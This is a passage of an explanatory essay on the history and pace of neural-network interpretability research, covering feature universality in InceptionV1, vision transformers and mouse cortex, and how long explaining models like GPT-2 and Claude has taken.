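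*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports a close parallel in a much newer network, the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To decide where to break a line of text, the model represents the number of characters so far on curved manifolds that families of features divide into discrete steps. The paper, which Olah co-authored, uses the manifold and feature descriptions together, without treating either as a mistake.

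On present evidence, the third reading best fits what the group said about its ten neurons, and "incomplete" describes its map of the layer better than "wrong" does. The case for "wrong" would be stronger if later layers turned out to use the continuous representation directly, in ways that no account of separate neurons could predict. Nobody seems to have tested this in InceptionV1. *Structuring Sparsity* describes its analysis of the curve block as purely statistical, and its experiments on changing a block's activity used an image generator. A comparable experiment in InceptionV1 would change the curve block's activity from one orientation to another, leave the rest of mixed3b alone, and check whether the neurons in mixed4a respond as if the curve itself had turned.

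## Whether the same features appear in other networks and in animals

The findings so far concern one network from 2014. The years spent studying it will save time on the next network only if universality holds, at least in part, meaning that different networks learn the same features and connect them in similar ways. Otherwise researchers would have to start again with each important model. Olah and colleagues compared this to a world where every species had different organelles in its cells, so biologists would study only a few important species. They also allowed for a mixed outcome, in which some lessons carry over and researchers have to learn the rest separately for each model.

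The hypothesis is uncontroversial for the first layer, because vision networks trained on photographs reliably learn Gabor filters there. Earlier researchers had also found that separately trained networks develop neurons with highly correlated activations in later layers. But correlation is not enough to show that two neurons detect the same feature, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would fire for many of the same photographs.

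Olah and colleagues described how researchers could get better evidence. Researchers would first study a feature closely enough to recognise it, then show that many networks form this feature and not just something correlated with it. To extend the claim to circuits, they would find matching features in several layers of each network and show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

By 2020 the group had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 as well as InceptionV1, and a couple of low-level features in some models trained on Places365, a different collection of photographs. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. They suspected that different networks generally learn the same features, but did not know whether these few examples were typical. The networks were also closely related, since all were convolutional networks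 that classified photographs.

In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah later discussed CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions instead of classifying them. He said that its early layers contain many of the same features as other vision models, and he counted this as further evidence for universality. He also said that CLIP contained many very different kinds of things. The head start may therefore be largest in early vision, which is also the part of InceptionV1 the group understood best.

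### High-low frequency detectors

Curve detectors are a fairly weak test of universality. Neuroscientists had already found them in animals, and it is easy to guess why a vision system would need them. High-low frequency detectors are a better test because the group had not expected them in any network.

High-low frequency detectors are neurons that fire where fine detail meets a smooth or blurred area. They make up fifteen of the 256 neurons in mixed3a, and each responds to its own range of angles. The name refers to spatial frequency, which is high in fine detail and low in smooth areas. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives examples such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head and the latticework of a microphone, both against a blurred background. The neurons also fire where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its shiny screen, and for the text of a watermark. They detect a change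 of texture, which often but not always marks the boundary of an object.

The weights show how the network builds these detectors. The strongest inputs come from two groups of neurons in the previous layer, conv2d2. One responds to fine texture in general and the other to smooth areas. All fifteen detectors use the same two groups but arrange them differently. A detector for fine detail on the left has positive weights from the fine-texture group on the left and negative ones on the right. Its weights from the smooth group are the reverse. If the weights are +1 and −1, and we ignore the narrow strip where the two sides meet, the sums are as follows:

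| Image | Fine texture (left, right) | Smooth (left, right) | Sum | Output after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers left, blurred sky right | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 20 |
| Blurred sky left, feathers right | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | −10 − 10 = −20 | 0 |
| Feathers on both sides | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 |
| Smooth dark wall left, smooth bright wall right | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | −10 + 10 = 0 | 0 |

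Unlike a high-low frequency detector, an edge detector would fire for the two walls in the last row. Many neurons in the next layer take positive input from detectors that face opposite ways, so they respond regardless of which side has the detail. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest connections to the high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries.

The group found similar families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In all three, the detectors were single neurons and sat between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. The group also took the weights leading into the detectors in three other networks and split them into two components per network. In each network, one component responded to fine detail and the other to smooth areas, with nearly opposite weights. This is the closest the thread came to the evidence that Olah and colleagues had asked for,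 because it covers how the feature is built as well as what it detects. But it covers only one step between layers, and the article gives examples without counting the networks where the group looked and found nothing.

### Cells in the mouse visual cortex

Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality if researchers found a previously unknown feature in an artificial network and biologists then found it in an animal. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Researchers who find curve detectors in a network may be seeing what they learned to look for from neuroscience, but that could not explain a feature discovered in a network first.

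The best candidate for such a result is in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, *Nature Neuroscience*, 2026). They wanted to know how much an image can change while a given neuron in a mouse's primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process vision, keeps responding strongly. They did not set out to test the prediction.

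On the first day, the researchers showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to an awake mouse and recorded thousands of neurons. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict how each neuron would respond to an image. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.71 with the real responses, after adjusting for noise in the recordings. The researchers then used the model much as the Circuits group used feature visualization with a diversity term. For each neuron, they generated the image that most excited the model's version of it, plus 20 images that differed as much as possible from each other while still producing at least 85% of that response. The next day, they showed these images to the same mouse. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image, fairly close to the 85% the model predicted.

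For many neurons, one part of the varied images always showed the same pattern, and the other part showed different pieces of a single texture. To check this, the researchers built new images with a fixed pattern in one part and random pieces of the texture in the other. These produced 86% of the response to the varied images, while images with texture throughout produced 31%. In about 77% of neurons, the texture part had a higher spatial frequency than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues note that this closely resembles the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks, and suggest that both may help find boundaries.

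The evidence about boundaries is less direct because it comes from the model, not from the mice. The researchers took photographs of birds, kept the outlines, and filled the bird and the background with stripes that differed in width, in angle, in both or in neither. The image that most excited the neuron contained a boundary for 99% of the model neurons, but three of the four kinds of image had one. A more informative comparison is with simulated textbook cells, most of which responded best to uniform stripes. Among the model neurons, the best boundary was a change in width alone for 39%, in angle alone for 22%, and in both for 38%.

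The model is itself a convolutional network, so a resemblance to other convolutional networks might come from the model and not the mouse. Two checks count against this. The simulated textbook cells showed almost no difference in frequency between the two parts when put through the same procedure, and a model with a different architecture produced similar images for the same neurons.

But the match with InceptionV1 is loose. The fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a respond to fine detail in general, while each mouse neuron responds best to a specific texture and a specific fixed pattern. When the researchers replaced a neuron's texture with one that suited another neuron, the response fell to 74%, and when they replaced the fixed pattern with random patches, it fell to 55%. The detectors in InceptionV1 are also a distinct family that makes up about 6% of their layer, while in the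 mouse the frequency difference is a tendency across most of the neurons. This tendency is weak for natural images, where the median correlation between a neuron's predicted response and the frequency was 0.09 in the texture part and −0.14 in the fixed part.

The researchers' wording became more cautious between versions. An earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), suggested in its abstract that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. The researchers omitted this from the published abstract. In the discussion, they say only that the feature may be common to both, and they call for comparisons with other species, such as monkeys.

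The result is therefore a partial confirmation. It is weaker evidence than a planned test would give, because nobody decided in advance what would count as a match. A direct test would show mice the patterns that the Circuits group used on InceptionV1, with high frequencies on one side and low frequencies on the other, and check whether some neurons respond to the contrast regardless of texture.

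Circuits are even harder to compare. For one mouse, researchers have both recordings of neurons and a map of the connections between them. Ding and colleagues used these data to study 706 connected pairs, and found that the receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the sending one. But the data included only 19 sending neurons, too few to show how a two-part neuron is built from its inputs, whereas in InceptionV1 all the corresponding weights are available.

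### Curve detectors in a vision transformer

A network with a different architecture is a harder test than another convolutional network. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches and uses a mechanism called attention, which lets each patch take in information from any other. Its early layers are therefore not restricted to small neighbourhoods, as those of InceptionV1 are.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined three vision transformers: one trained to classify ImageNet photographs, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from every layer and labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. Features in early layers mostly concerned colours and lines, and those in later layers concerned objects and their parts, the same general order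 as in convolutional networks.

They included curve detectors. The researchers repeated the Circuits group's experiment with drawn curves and found that each curve detector in the classifier's second layer fired for a particular angle, and that together the detectors covered all angles. They then traced what activates one feature in a later layer that detects the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a simpler curve detector, and line and simple curve detectors together feed the final one. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors from the same kinds of features in the same order.

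The similarity is striking because nothing in the transformer's design requires it. But the researchers published this analysis for only one curve feature. In the most specific part of the InceptionV1 account, the positive weights from an early curve detector to a later one with a similar orientation form the shape of the curve. The transformer researchers' method could not have found this, because they averaged each feature over all patches, which discards position, and estimated how much one feature affects another without explaining what attention does in between. Their study therefore shows that the two networks use similar parts, but not that they arrange them in the same way.

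The researchers also looked for curve detectors because InceptionV1 was known to have them. Such a search can show that a familiar feature recurs, but not what share of all features recur. Some features clearly depended on the architecture. The transformers had position detectors, which fire only in certain rows, columns or patches, and one early corner detector failed when the corner was split between two patches. This fits the mixed outcome Olah and colleagues had allowed for.

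Some newer work on vision transformers doesn't allow such comparisons. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, define a circuit as a set of connections between a transformer's larger components, such as its attention heads. To find the circuit for zebras, they replace the signals on other connections with those from a copy of the photograph with the zebra painted out, and check that the network still recognises the zebra. This identifies the connections that matter for a category but not features such as lines and curves, so it can't show whether the network reuses InceptionV1's circuits.

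### Nine networks compared neuron by neuron

In a 2023 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that later networks are at least as easy to understand as InceptionV1, as one might expect if they contain familiar features. People predicted the behaviour of neurons in nine networks, which ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some had been trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons, and 76,000 of the responses passed every quality check.

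None of the later networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs, including a vision transformer, scored somewhat worse. Most differences were small, and when people had photographs as examples, their accuracy was close to 80% for every network. InceptionV1 may have had an advantage when the examples were feature visualizations, because researchers had developed that method mainly on InceptionV1, but this can't explain the results with photographs. The ranking might also change on a harder task, but the researchers tried harder versions with only two networks, neither of which was InceptionV1.

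Zimmermann and colleagues' results suggest that size alone doesn't lead networks to represent each feature with its own neuron instead of storing features in superposition. They had good reason to expect improvement, because a larger network has more neurons that could each represent a single feature.

Both studies can be right because universality is a claim about features, while the 2023 comparison tested neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues state that their approach assumes each feature is the activity of a single neuron. In the earlier example, two neurons store three features, with one firing for dogs and cars and the other for cats and cars. A second network with three neurons could have a separate neuron for each feature. The two networks would have the same features, but the second would be much easier to understand neuron by neuron.

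The transformer study supports this explanation. Its researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated features and raw neurons without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret in every layer. Circuits made of features also accounted for more of the classifier's output (a score of 94%) than circuits made of neurons (61%).

The two studies are not fully comparable. Zimmermann and colleagues tested neurons inside the transformers' layers, while the 2025 study used the running total that the layers add to, where there is less reason to expect features to line up with single neurons. Participants in the 2025 study also judged whether a feature seemed interpretable, which is easier than predicting its response to a new photograph. A fairer comparison would be to extract features from both InceptionV1 and a transformer and give people the same prediction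 task for each.

The transformer study also gives an idea of how large the head start is. Its researchers knew to look for curve detectors, had an experiment ready to confirm them, and could recognise the circuit when they found it. They still had to train new autoencoders for each model and label all 6,600 features by hand, because they knew that a network probably contained a curve detector but not where it was.

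## What the six years between release and explanation consisted of

Researchers who recognise a feature from an earlier network save the time someone else spent working it out. For InceptionV1, that time is hard to give as a single number. Researchers had a picture of what excites each neuron about three years after the model's release, and published their first explanations of the weights after about five and a half. More than twelve years after the release, nobody has explained the whole network.

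Each of these figures is a release-to-understanding lag, the time between the model's release and an account of it that meets a stated standard. The choice of standard matters much more than the release date, which is clear enough because the paper that introduced InceptionV1 appeared in September 2014.

| Standard | First met by | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picture of what most excites each neuron | *Feature Visualization* | November 2017 | 3.1 years |
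| An explanation of selected neurons and the weights between them | Olah and colleagues | March 2020 | 5.5 years |
| A large circuit rebuilt by hand from its explanation | Cammarata and colleagues | January 2021 | 6.4 years |
| An understandable network that can replace the original | nobody | – | over 12 years so far |

Gabriel Goh, a member of the Circuits group, proposed the last standard in the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a blog post about how Olah thought interpretability could make advanced AI safer. Goh's working definition was a network that people can interpret and that can replace the original without affecting its final accuracy. The definition allowed rounding the weights and deleting weights that make no difference, but Goh said the group was not interested in approximations. It took roughly six years from InceptionV1's release for a circuit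 to meet the third standard, and that circuit contains less than 1% of the model's weights.

In the same discussion, Olah warned against "moving the goal post". As he remembered it, nobody in 2013 expected this much progress on vision models, and many people thought it was impossible to really understand them. Once the progress came, people usually responded that other kinds of model would be different. Olah thought this concern was reasonable but worried that it distorted people's sense of what was feasible. The opposite mistake is to make the lag look short by counting a picture of each neuron as understanding. Deciding first what counts as understanding makes both mistakes less likely.

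Publication dates also make the lag look somewhat longer than it was. Before *Zoom In* came out, Olah had presented its ideas in a keynote at the 2019 VISxAI workshop and informally at several research institutes. The group's work on curves goes back to mid-2018, when Olah noticed that the curve neurons formed a family. He soon made early versions of the experiments that the group published in 2020.

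The Circuits thread's first article came out on 10 March 2020 and its last in April 2021. The group's research on individual neurons in InceptionV1 goes back further, to about 2017.

### False starts, tools and study

When InceptionV1 came out, few people were trying to work out how such networks reach their answers. Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the conventional wisdom for decades had been that neural networks were inscrutable, and that Olah was one of the first to try to understand them systematically. Amodei later founded the AI company Anthropic with Olah and others, and says that what he saw personally colours his account, but Olah's recollections are similar.

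Olah wrote in 2019 that he had been obsessed with the inside of neural networks for almost seven years, so he must have started around 2013, before the model existed. He described roughly the first three years as full of false starts. Two of the dead ends were visualizing very small networks and using dimensionality reduction, which compresses a layer's hundreds of activations into a few numbers that people can plot.

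DeepDream followed in 2015. It changes a picture to increase the activity of a whole layer, which fills the picture with whatever the layer responds to. The results looked psychedelic, and a small art movement formed around the code. Olah found DeepDream very exciting, but estimated that he needed about two more years to understand what it meant and how to use it as a scientific tool. That estimate fits the publication date of *Feature Visualization*, which applied the same techniques to single neurons in November 2017.

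Much of the work in these years went into removing noise from the optimized images. In 2009, five years before InceptionV1, Erhan and others had introduced the idea of optimizing an image to excite a neuron. *Feature Visualization* lists ten notable papers on the noise problem, eight of them from 2015 and 2016. The remedies included blurring the image at each step and using a second network to keep it realistic. Several groups were therefore working on interpretability, but they were trying to produce better images, and hardly anyone was studying the weights.

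In March 2018, Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a blog post by Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan, acknowledged that the previous year's work, despite its good pictures, had not shown how neurons connect to what the network does in practice. They had since found a way to estimate, for instance, how far a floppy-ear detector raises the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". This method linked neurons to the final answer but did not explain how the network computes the neurons themselves. They also released Lucid, a software library that let anyone reproduce their pictures.

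Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights in the same year. Few people did this work, according to the statement of contributions in *Zoom In*. Goh extended Olah's first attempts and found the first recurring pattern, in which negative weights make a neuron more specialized. Cammarata then worked on larger and deeper circuits and studied curves in detail, while Ludwig Schubert analysed the high-low frequency detectors and others built software. The project's chat channel had more than 300 members when Olah gave his 2020 talk, but he counted only about 20 active participants. By January 2021 the channel had more than 600.

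If DeepDream is placed in the middle of 2015, the 6.4 years to the rebuilt curve circuit divide as follows:

- **False starts:** a little under one year, from the model's release to DeepDream.
- **Building tools:** about 2.4 years, from DeepDream to *Feature Visualization*.
- **Studying the network:** about 3.2 years, from *Feature Visualization* to *Curve Circuits*.

These periods overlapped. The group was still developing tools in 2019, when it published activation atlases, and one of the thread's last articles, *Visualizing Weights*, is about methods for reading weights. The shortage of people lasted throughout.

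One reason for the shortage was that understanding a network did little to improve it. In 2018, Olah asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all wanted steps they could take to improve their models. Studying InceptionV1 seemed to yield one. Its detectors of three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, so a designer who wanted the network to detect curvature better could add neurons there. But Olah wrote that while the group was working this out, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

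Adding people would probably have shortened the third period most, because a group can divide neurons among its members. The effect on the second period is harder to say, because the difficulty then was finding a method that worked and realising what it was good for. Only the third period was spent mainly on the particular neurons and weights of InceptionV1. The false starts and the work on noise would have been much the same for any vision network of the time.

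### Effort per neuron

By March 2020, Olah and colleagues had spent "thousands of hours" studying individual neurons. A full-time researcher works about 2,000 hours a year. They planned to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. However, they wrote that they had understood the basics at first glance, and that a glance is usually enough to see the main function of a neuron family.

These statements imply very different amounts of work for a network of 10,000 neurons. The table assumes one person working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year.

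| Pace | Time for ten neurons | Time for 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A glance, taken as one minute per neuron | 10 minutes | 4 weeks |
| The group's average, taken as one hour per neuron | 10 hours | 5 years |
| The curve study as planned | 1 week | 20 years |
| The curve study as it turned out, taken as three months | 3 months | 250 years |

The average in the second row is 3,000 hours divided by the roughly 3,000 neurons that Olah said the group understood quite well. "Thousands of hours" could also mean 9,000, which would raise the average to three hours and the total to 15 years. The last row is equally rough, because the group did not report how many months the curve study took or how many people worked on it full time. At the pace in the last row, ten researchers would still need 25 years.

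An estimate of 250 years to reverse engineer a whole network is almost certainly too high, although the group recognised that its slowest pace might seem worrying. The curve study produced methods that researchers can reuse on other neurons, such as drawn test images and circuit editing. The group also chose curves partly to persuade sceptics that such detectors exist, which takes more evidence than a working description does.

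Four weeks is too low an estimate for any standard beyond the first. A glance at a neuron's feature visualization and some photographs suggests what the neuron mainly does, but shows nothing about how the network computes it. The outside tests of feature visualization also suggest that the group trusted such glances too much.

The group understood only about 30% of the neurons, and the fast pace doesn't explain that either. If a glance at each neuron were enough, one person could have finished the network in a month, and Olah had set out to spend at least a little time on every neuron. More time spent looking at the remaining neurons would not have solved the problem, at least for the polysemantic ones, which Gorton calls a "roadblock" for any analysis based on neurons.

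The wait for a better method was about as long as the better-known lag between InceptionV1's release and its explanation. In November 2017, *Feature Visualization* concluded from polysemantic examples that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks. Anthropic published its first results with sparse autoencoders almost six years later, in October 2023, according to the list of papers in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Those results came from a small language model, and Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1 eight months later.

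### A lag with no end date

The lag can't yet be calculated for the whole model, because no account of it meets the standard. In January 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team still referred only to successes in reverse engineering "portions" of InceptionV1 in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. By December 2026, the model had been public for a little over twelve years.

Statisticians call such an observation censored. If a light bulb is still burning when a twelve-year test ends, the testers know only that it lasts more than twelve years. Recording its lifetime as twelve years would be wrong, and leaving it out would make bulbs in general look shorter-lived than they are. Twelve years is likewise only a lower bound on the time needed to understand InceptionV1 completely, and it gives no reason to expect that understanding in year thirteen.

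The bound is also weak evidence of how difficult the problem is, because it includes time when hardly anyone was working on it. The Circuits thread published nothing after April 2021, and Gorton returned to the model more than three years later. If ten people had studied a network continuously for twelve years without success, that would be much better evidence that full understanding is out of reach.

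### Why the work stopped

Around the end of the thread, in December 2020, Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team, left with some colleagues to help start Anthropic, according to the introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Amodei writes that when he and Olah left, they decided to apply interpretability to language, then an emerging area, and spent 2021 developing the basic mathematics and software for it. Their first paper on circuits in language models came out that December.

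The thread's last articles therefore appeared after Olah had left OpenAI. *Curve Circuits* is dated 30 January 2021, and *Visualizing Weights* followed five days later. At least part of the work was older, since Cammarata and colleagues say that much of the research on curve neurons predates the decision to split it into separate articles. They had planned three articles on curves, covering the neurons' behaviour, their circuits and a comparison between models, but the comparison never appeared in the thread.

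In July 2021, three months after the last article, the journal paused. Distill (2021) attributed the pause to burnout among its volunteer editors and the friction of running a journal. Editors had often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early submission, and then had to decide whether to accept work they had helped to write. The pause was meant to last a year but could be extended indefinitely.

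Distill's pause is a poor explanation for the end of the project, because it came too late and Distill explicitly allowed existing threads to continue. Burnout could still have played a part, since Olah and Cammarata were among the four people who drafted the announcement, but the announcement describes exhaustion with editing, not research.

No member of the group appears to have said in print why work on InceptionV1 ended. Judging from the dates, the most likely explanation is that the person who had started the project moved to a company that had chosen to study language models, the group published what was nearly ready, and nobody took over the rest. Attention had begun to shift before the thread ended. In March 2021, Olah and others published a study of neurons in CLIP, some of which also respond to written words.

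Polysemantic neurons don't explain why the group turned from InceptionV1 to language models, though they may have made InceptionV1's later layers less attractive to study. Amodei reports that the problem was worse in language models, where the vast majority of neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts, and that it blocked progress for a while. Anthropic's researchers kept working on language models anyway, which suggests that they cared more about which model they understood than about how easy it was to understand.

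## Does the six-year gap predict the gap for language models?

When the people who had studied InceptionV1 moved on to language models, they turned to systems that companies replace within a year or two. If every model took as long to explain as InceptionV1 did, the explanation would always come too late. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The first account of InceptionV1 at the level of circuits came about six years after the model's release.
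2. The work itself needed that time.
3. Language models are larger than InceptionV1 and no easier to read.
4. Earlier findings and tools do not make up for the difference.
5. Research labour will not grow fast enough to make up for it.
6. So companies will replace each language model before anyone understands it.

Nobody appears to have published this argument with InceptionV1 as its starting point, so this version is a reconstruction. It relies on the unstated premise that language models stay in use for much less than six years. That premise is safe, since Anthropic published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet's features in 2024 and its researchers were writing about Claude Mythos 5.2 by the end of 2026.

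The first premise is true and the second is mostly false. The other three depend on how much one means by "understand".

### Amodei's race

The closest published argument is in Amodei's 2025 essay, which describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". Amodei compares two forecasts rather than extrapolating from InceptionV1. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability will become an "MRI for AI", a checkup that reliably diagnoses problems even in very advanced models. He also thinks AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

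If these forecasts are taken literally, the checkup would arrive between 2030 and 2035, at least three years after the AI it is meant to examine. Amodei wanted more researchers to join the field, and he argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. Even two full years would be shorter than the smallest gap between his dates, so most of the gain would have to come from faster research. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

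Amodei's argument is more careful than the reconstructed one in two ways. He asks for a diagnosis, which may require much less than a full account of the model. He also says the race isn't all-or-nothing, because each advance makes it more likely that someone will catch a problem. The reconstructed argument assumes that understanding arrives on a single date. Amodei was optimistic because the pace had changed. He says that a year before he wrote, researchers could neither trace a network's thoughts nor identify millions of concepts inside it. If he is right, the pace of the 2010s is a poor guide to how long it will take to understand language models.

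### What one slow case can show

Six years is a single observation, so it is weak evidence about the average lag. If the lags of different models follow an exponential distribution, a common simple assumption for waiting times, one lag of 5.5 years is compatible with an average anywhere from 1.5 to about 220 years at 95% confidence. The six-year figure also reflects a modest standard, an explanation of selected neurons and weights.

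The second premise fails mainly because only about half of the 6.4 years before the curve circuit was rebuilt went into studying the network. Few people took part in that work.

If a recent reinterpretation is right, even more of the delay was avoidable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's confusing neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found the circuit that seemed to spread a car detector over several dog neurons. It was the only example of its kind the group published, and Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later neuron reads the combination back out. He blames flaws in the network's design, which overloaded its later layers, and weak tools, which made those layers look worse than they were.

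According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts is detecting a V shape they share. In 2020 the group had looked at the neuron's feature visualizations and seen no common pattern.

His main evidence is a set of new networks. He retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. The group had found almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one car detector for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons made networks combine unrelated things in one neuron, the small versions should have been full of such mixtures instead.

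Cammarata calls the improved version the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. That is close to the challenge Olah set in 2020, but the network is a retrained relative of InceptionV1, so the time it takes to understand the released model is still unknown. He judged the neurons himself, and he presents the essay as informal and a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Cammarata's claim would be more convincing if outsiders had to predict the neurons' responses in both versions of the network, as people did in Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison of nine networks.

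If Cammarata is right, researchers spent years working on tools for a problem that didn't exist. But a forecaster can't simply subtract that time from the six-year gap, because research on language models will include mistakes as well.

### Whether language models are harder to read

Language models are larger than InceptionV1. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million weights, or 18 times as many. Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba released in 2025, has about 32 billion, nearly 5,000 times as many as InceptionV1. In a language model, "neuron" usually means a unit in the layers that process each position of the text separately. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these. At one hour per neuron, roughly the Circuits group's average, one person working full time would need about 800 years to study them all.

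It is less clear that each neuron is as hard to read as people once thought. Amodei recalls that most neurons looked incoherent in 2021, and measurements from 2023 were consistent with this. Cammarata cites a study of a small language model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. He also cites his own project at OpenAI, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its least strict measure.

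Cammarata's figures for Qwen3-32B are very different. Many neurons in such models have strong negative responses as well as strong positive ones, and he counts the two directions separately. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of these directions had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The models, the tools and the definition of success all changed, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress. Cammarata also says the share depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as "one thing".

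He thinks most of the remaining confusion has a benign cause, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron at first responded only to the letters "iy". During training it came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to the full phrase "do it yourself", where the two letters aren't adjacent. Each trigger grew out of the one before, but someone who saw the neuron only after training might think they were unrelated.

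A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each piece of text. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at every step, the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. Most of what neurons contribute therefore comes from their strong responses, which AI agents could describe in a few words.

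They tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A second AI model used a neuron's description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off, measured the damage to the model's predictions, and put back activity simulated from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
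- Agents wrote texts that excited neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The 95% comes from an easy test, like the 2020 experiments in which people chose between two very different photographs. Random text rarely has anything to do with a given neuron, so the description "ships" might score as well as "the Titanic" for a neuron that responds only to the Titanic. The 73% is better evidence because it measures how much of the neuron's effect the description captures and uses deletion as a baseline.

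Cammarata co-wrote this study, so it is not independent support for his essay. But Arora, Wu and colleagues also found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. They built a method for tracing circuits directly between neurons.

Other difficulties have little to do with single neurons. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes models that use different procedures for slight variations of one task, and models in which several independent clusters of components do exactly the same thing. When researchers switch off one part, other parts sometimes take over its function. If two clusters can each do a job alone, a researcher who deletes them one at a time sees no effect and may conclude that neither matters.

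Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a critic of Cammarata's essay, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. His figure contradicts Cammarata's 90% less than it seems to, because someone can know the main job of most neurons without knowing how millions of them work together to write a proof or plan a deception. The third premise is right about size but, on the evidence of 2026, probably wrong about single neurons. Nobody has settled whether it is right about the computations those neurons perform together.

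### Intervals for language models so far

The fourth premise is that findings and tools from earlier models save too little time. If the same features and circuits recur in later models, researchers at least know what to look for, though they still have to find them. The time saved by tools is easier to assess, because several language models now have results that can be dated.

| Model | Release | Result | Interval | What the researchers explained |
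|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | February 2019 | indirect-object circuit, November 2022 | 3.7 years | selected components and their connections, for one kind of sentence |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | millions of features, May 2024 | under 3 months | what many features respond to |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | traced circuits, March 2025 | about 5 months | steps between features, for chosen prompts |
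| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | preliminary neuron audits, October 2026 | 1.5 years | the main job of sampled neurons |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | internal activity put into words during an audit | before release | what the model was representing at chosen moments |

The intervals end at well-known results, which are not always the earliest. The five results also meet very different standards, as the last column shows, so the intervals alone don't establish that the lag has shrunk from nearly four years to nothing.

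The GPT-2 result is the most similar to the work on InceptionV1. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues attribute this to several groups of attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to stop later heads from attending to "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the end of the sentence. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026).

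Like *Zoom In*, which came 5.5 years after InceptionV1, the GPT-2 result explains selected parts of a model and the connections between them, though only for one kind of sentence. Much of the 3.7 years passed before the methods existed. Anthropic published its basic mathematics for circuits in language models in December 2021, only eleven months before the GPT-2 result.

For Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers used sparse autoencoders to list features and describe what each responds to. This list is comparable to the pictures of neurons that *Feature Visualization* provided for InceptionV1 after three years, and it doesn't explain how the model computes the features. Amodei says researchers found over 30 million features but suspects that even a small model has a billion or more, in which case the list would have covered about 3% at most.

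The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku added connections between features. In Amodei's example, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with a feature for "capital" leads to Austin. Like the earlier work, this explains selected parts of the model, but for one prompt at a time. When Amodei wrote, researchers had found a small number of such circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

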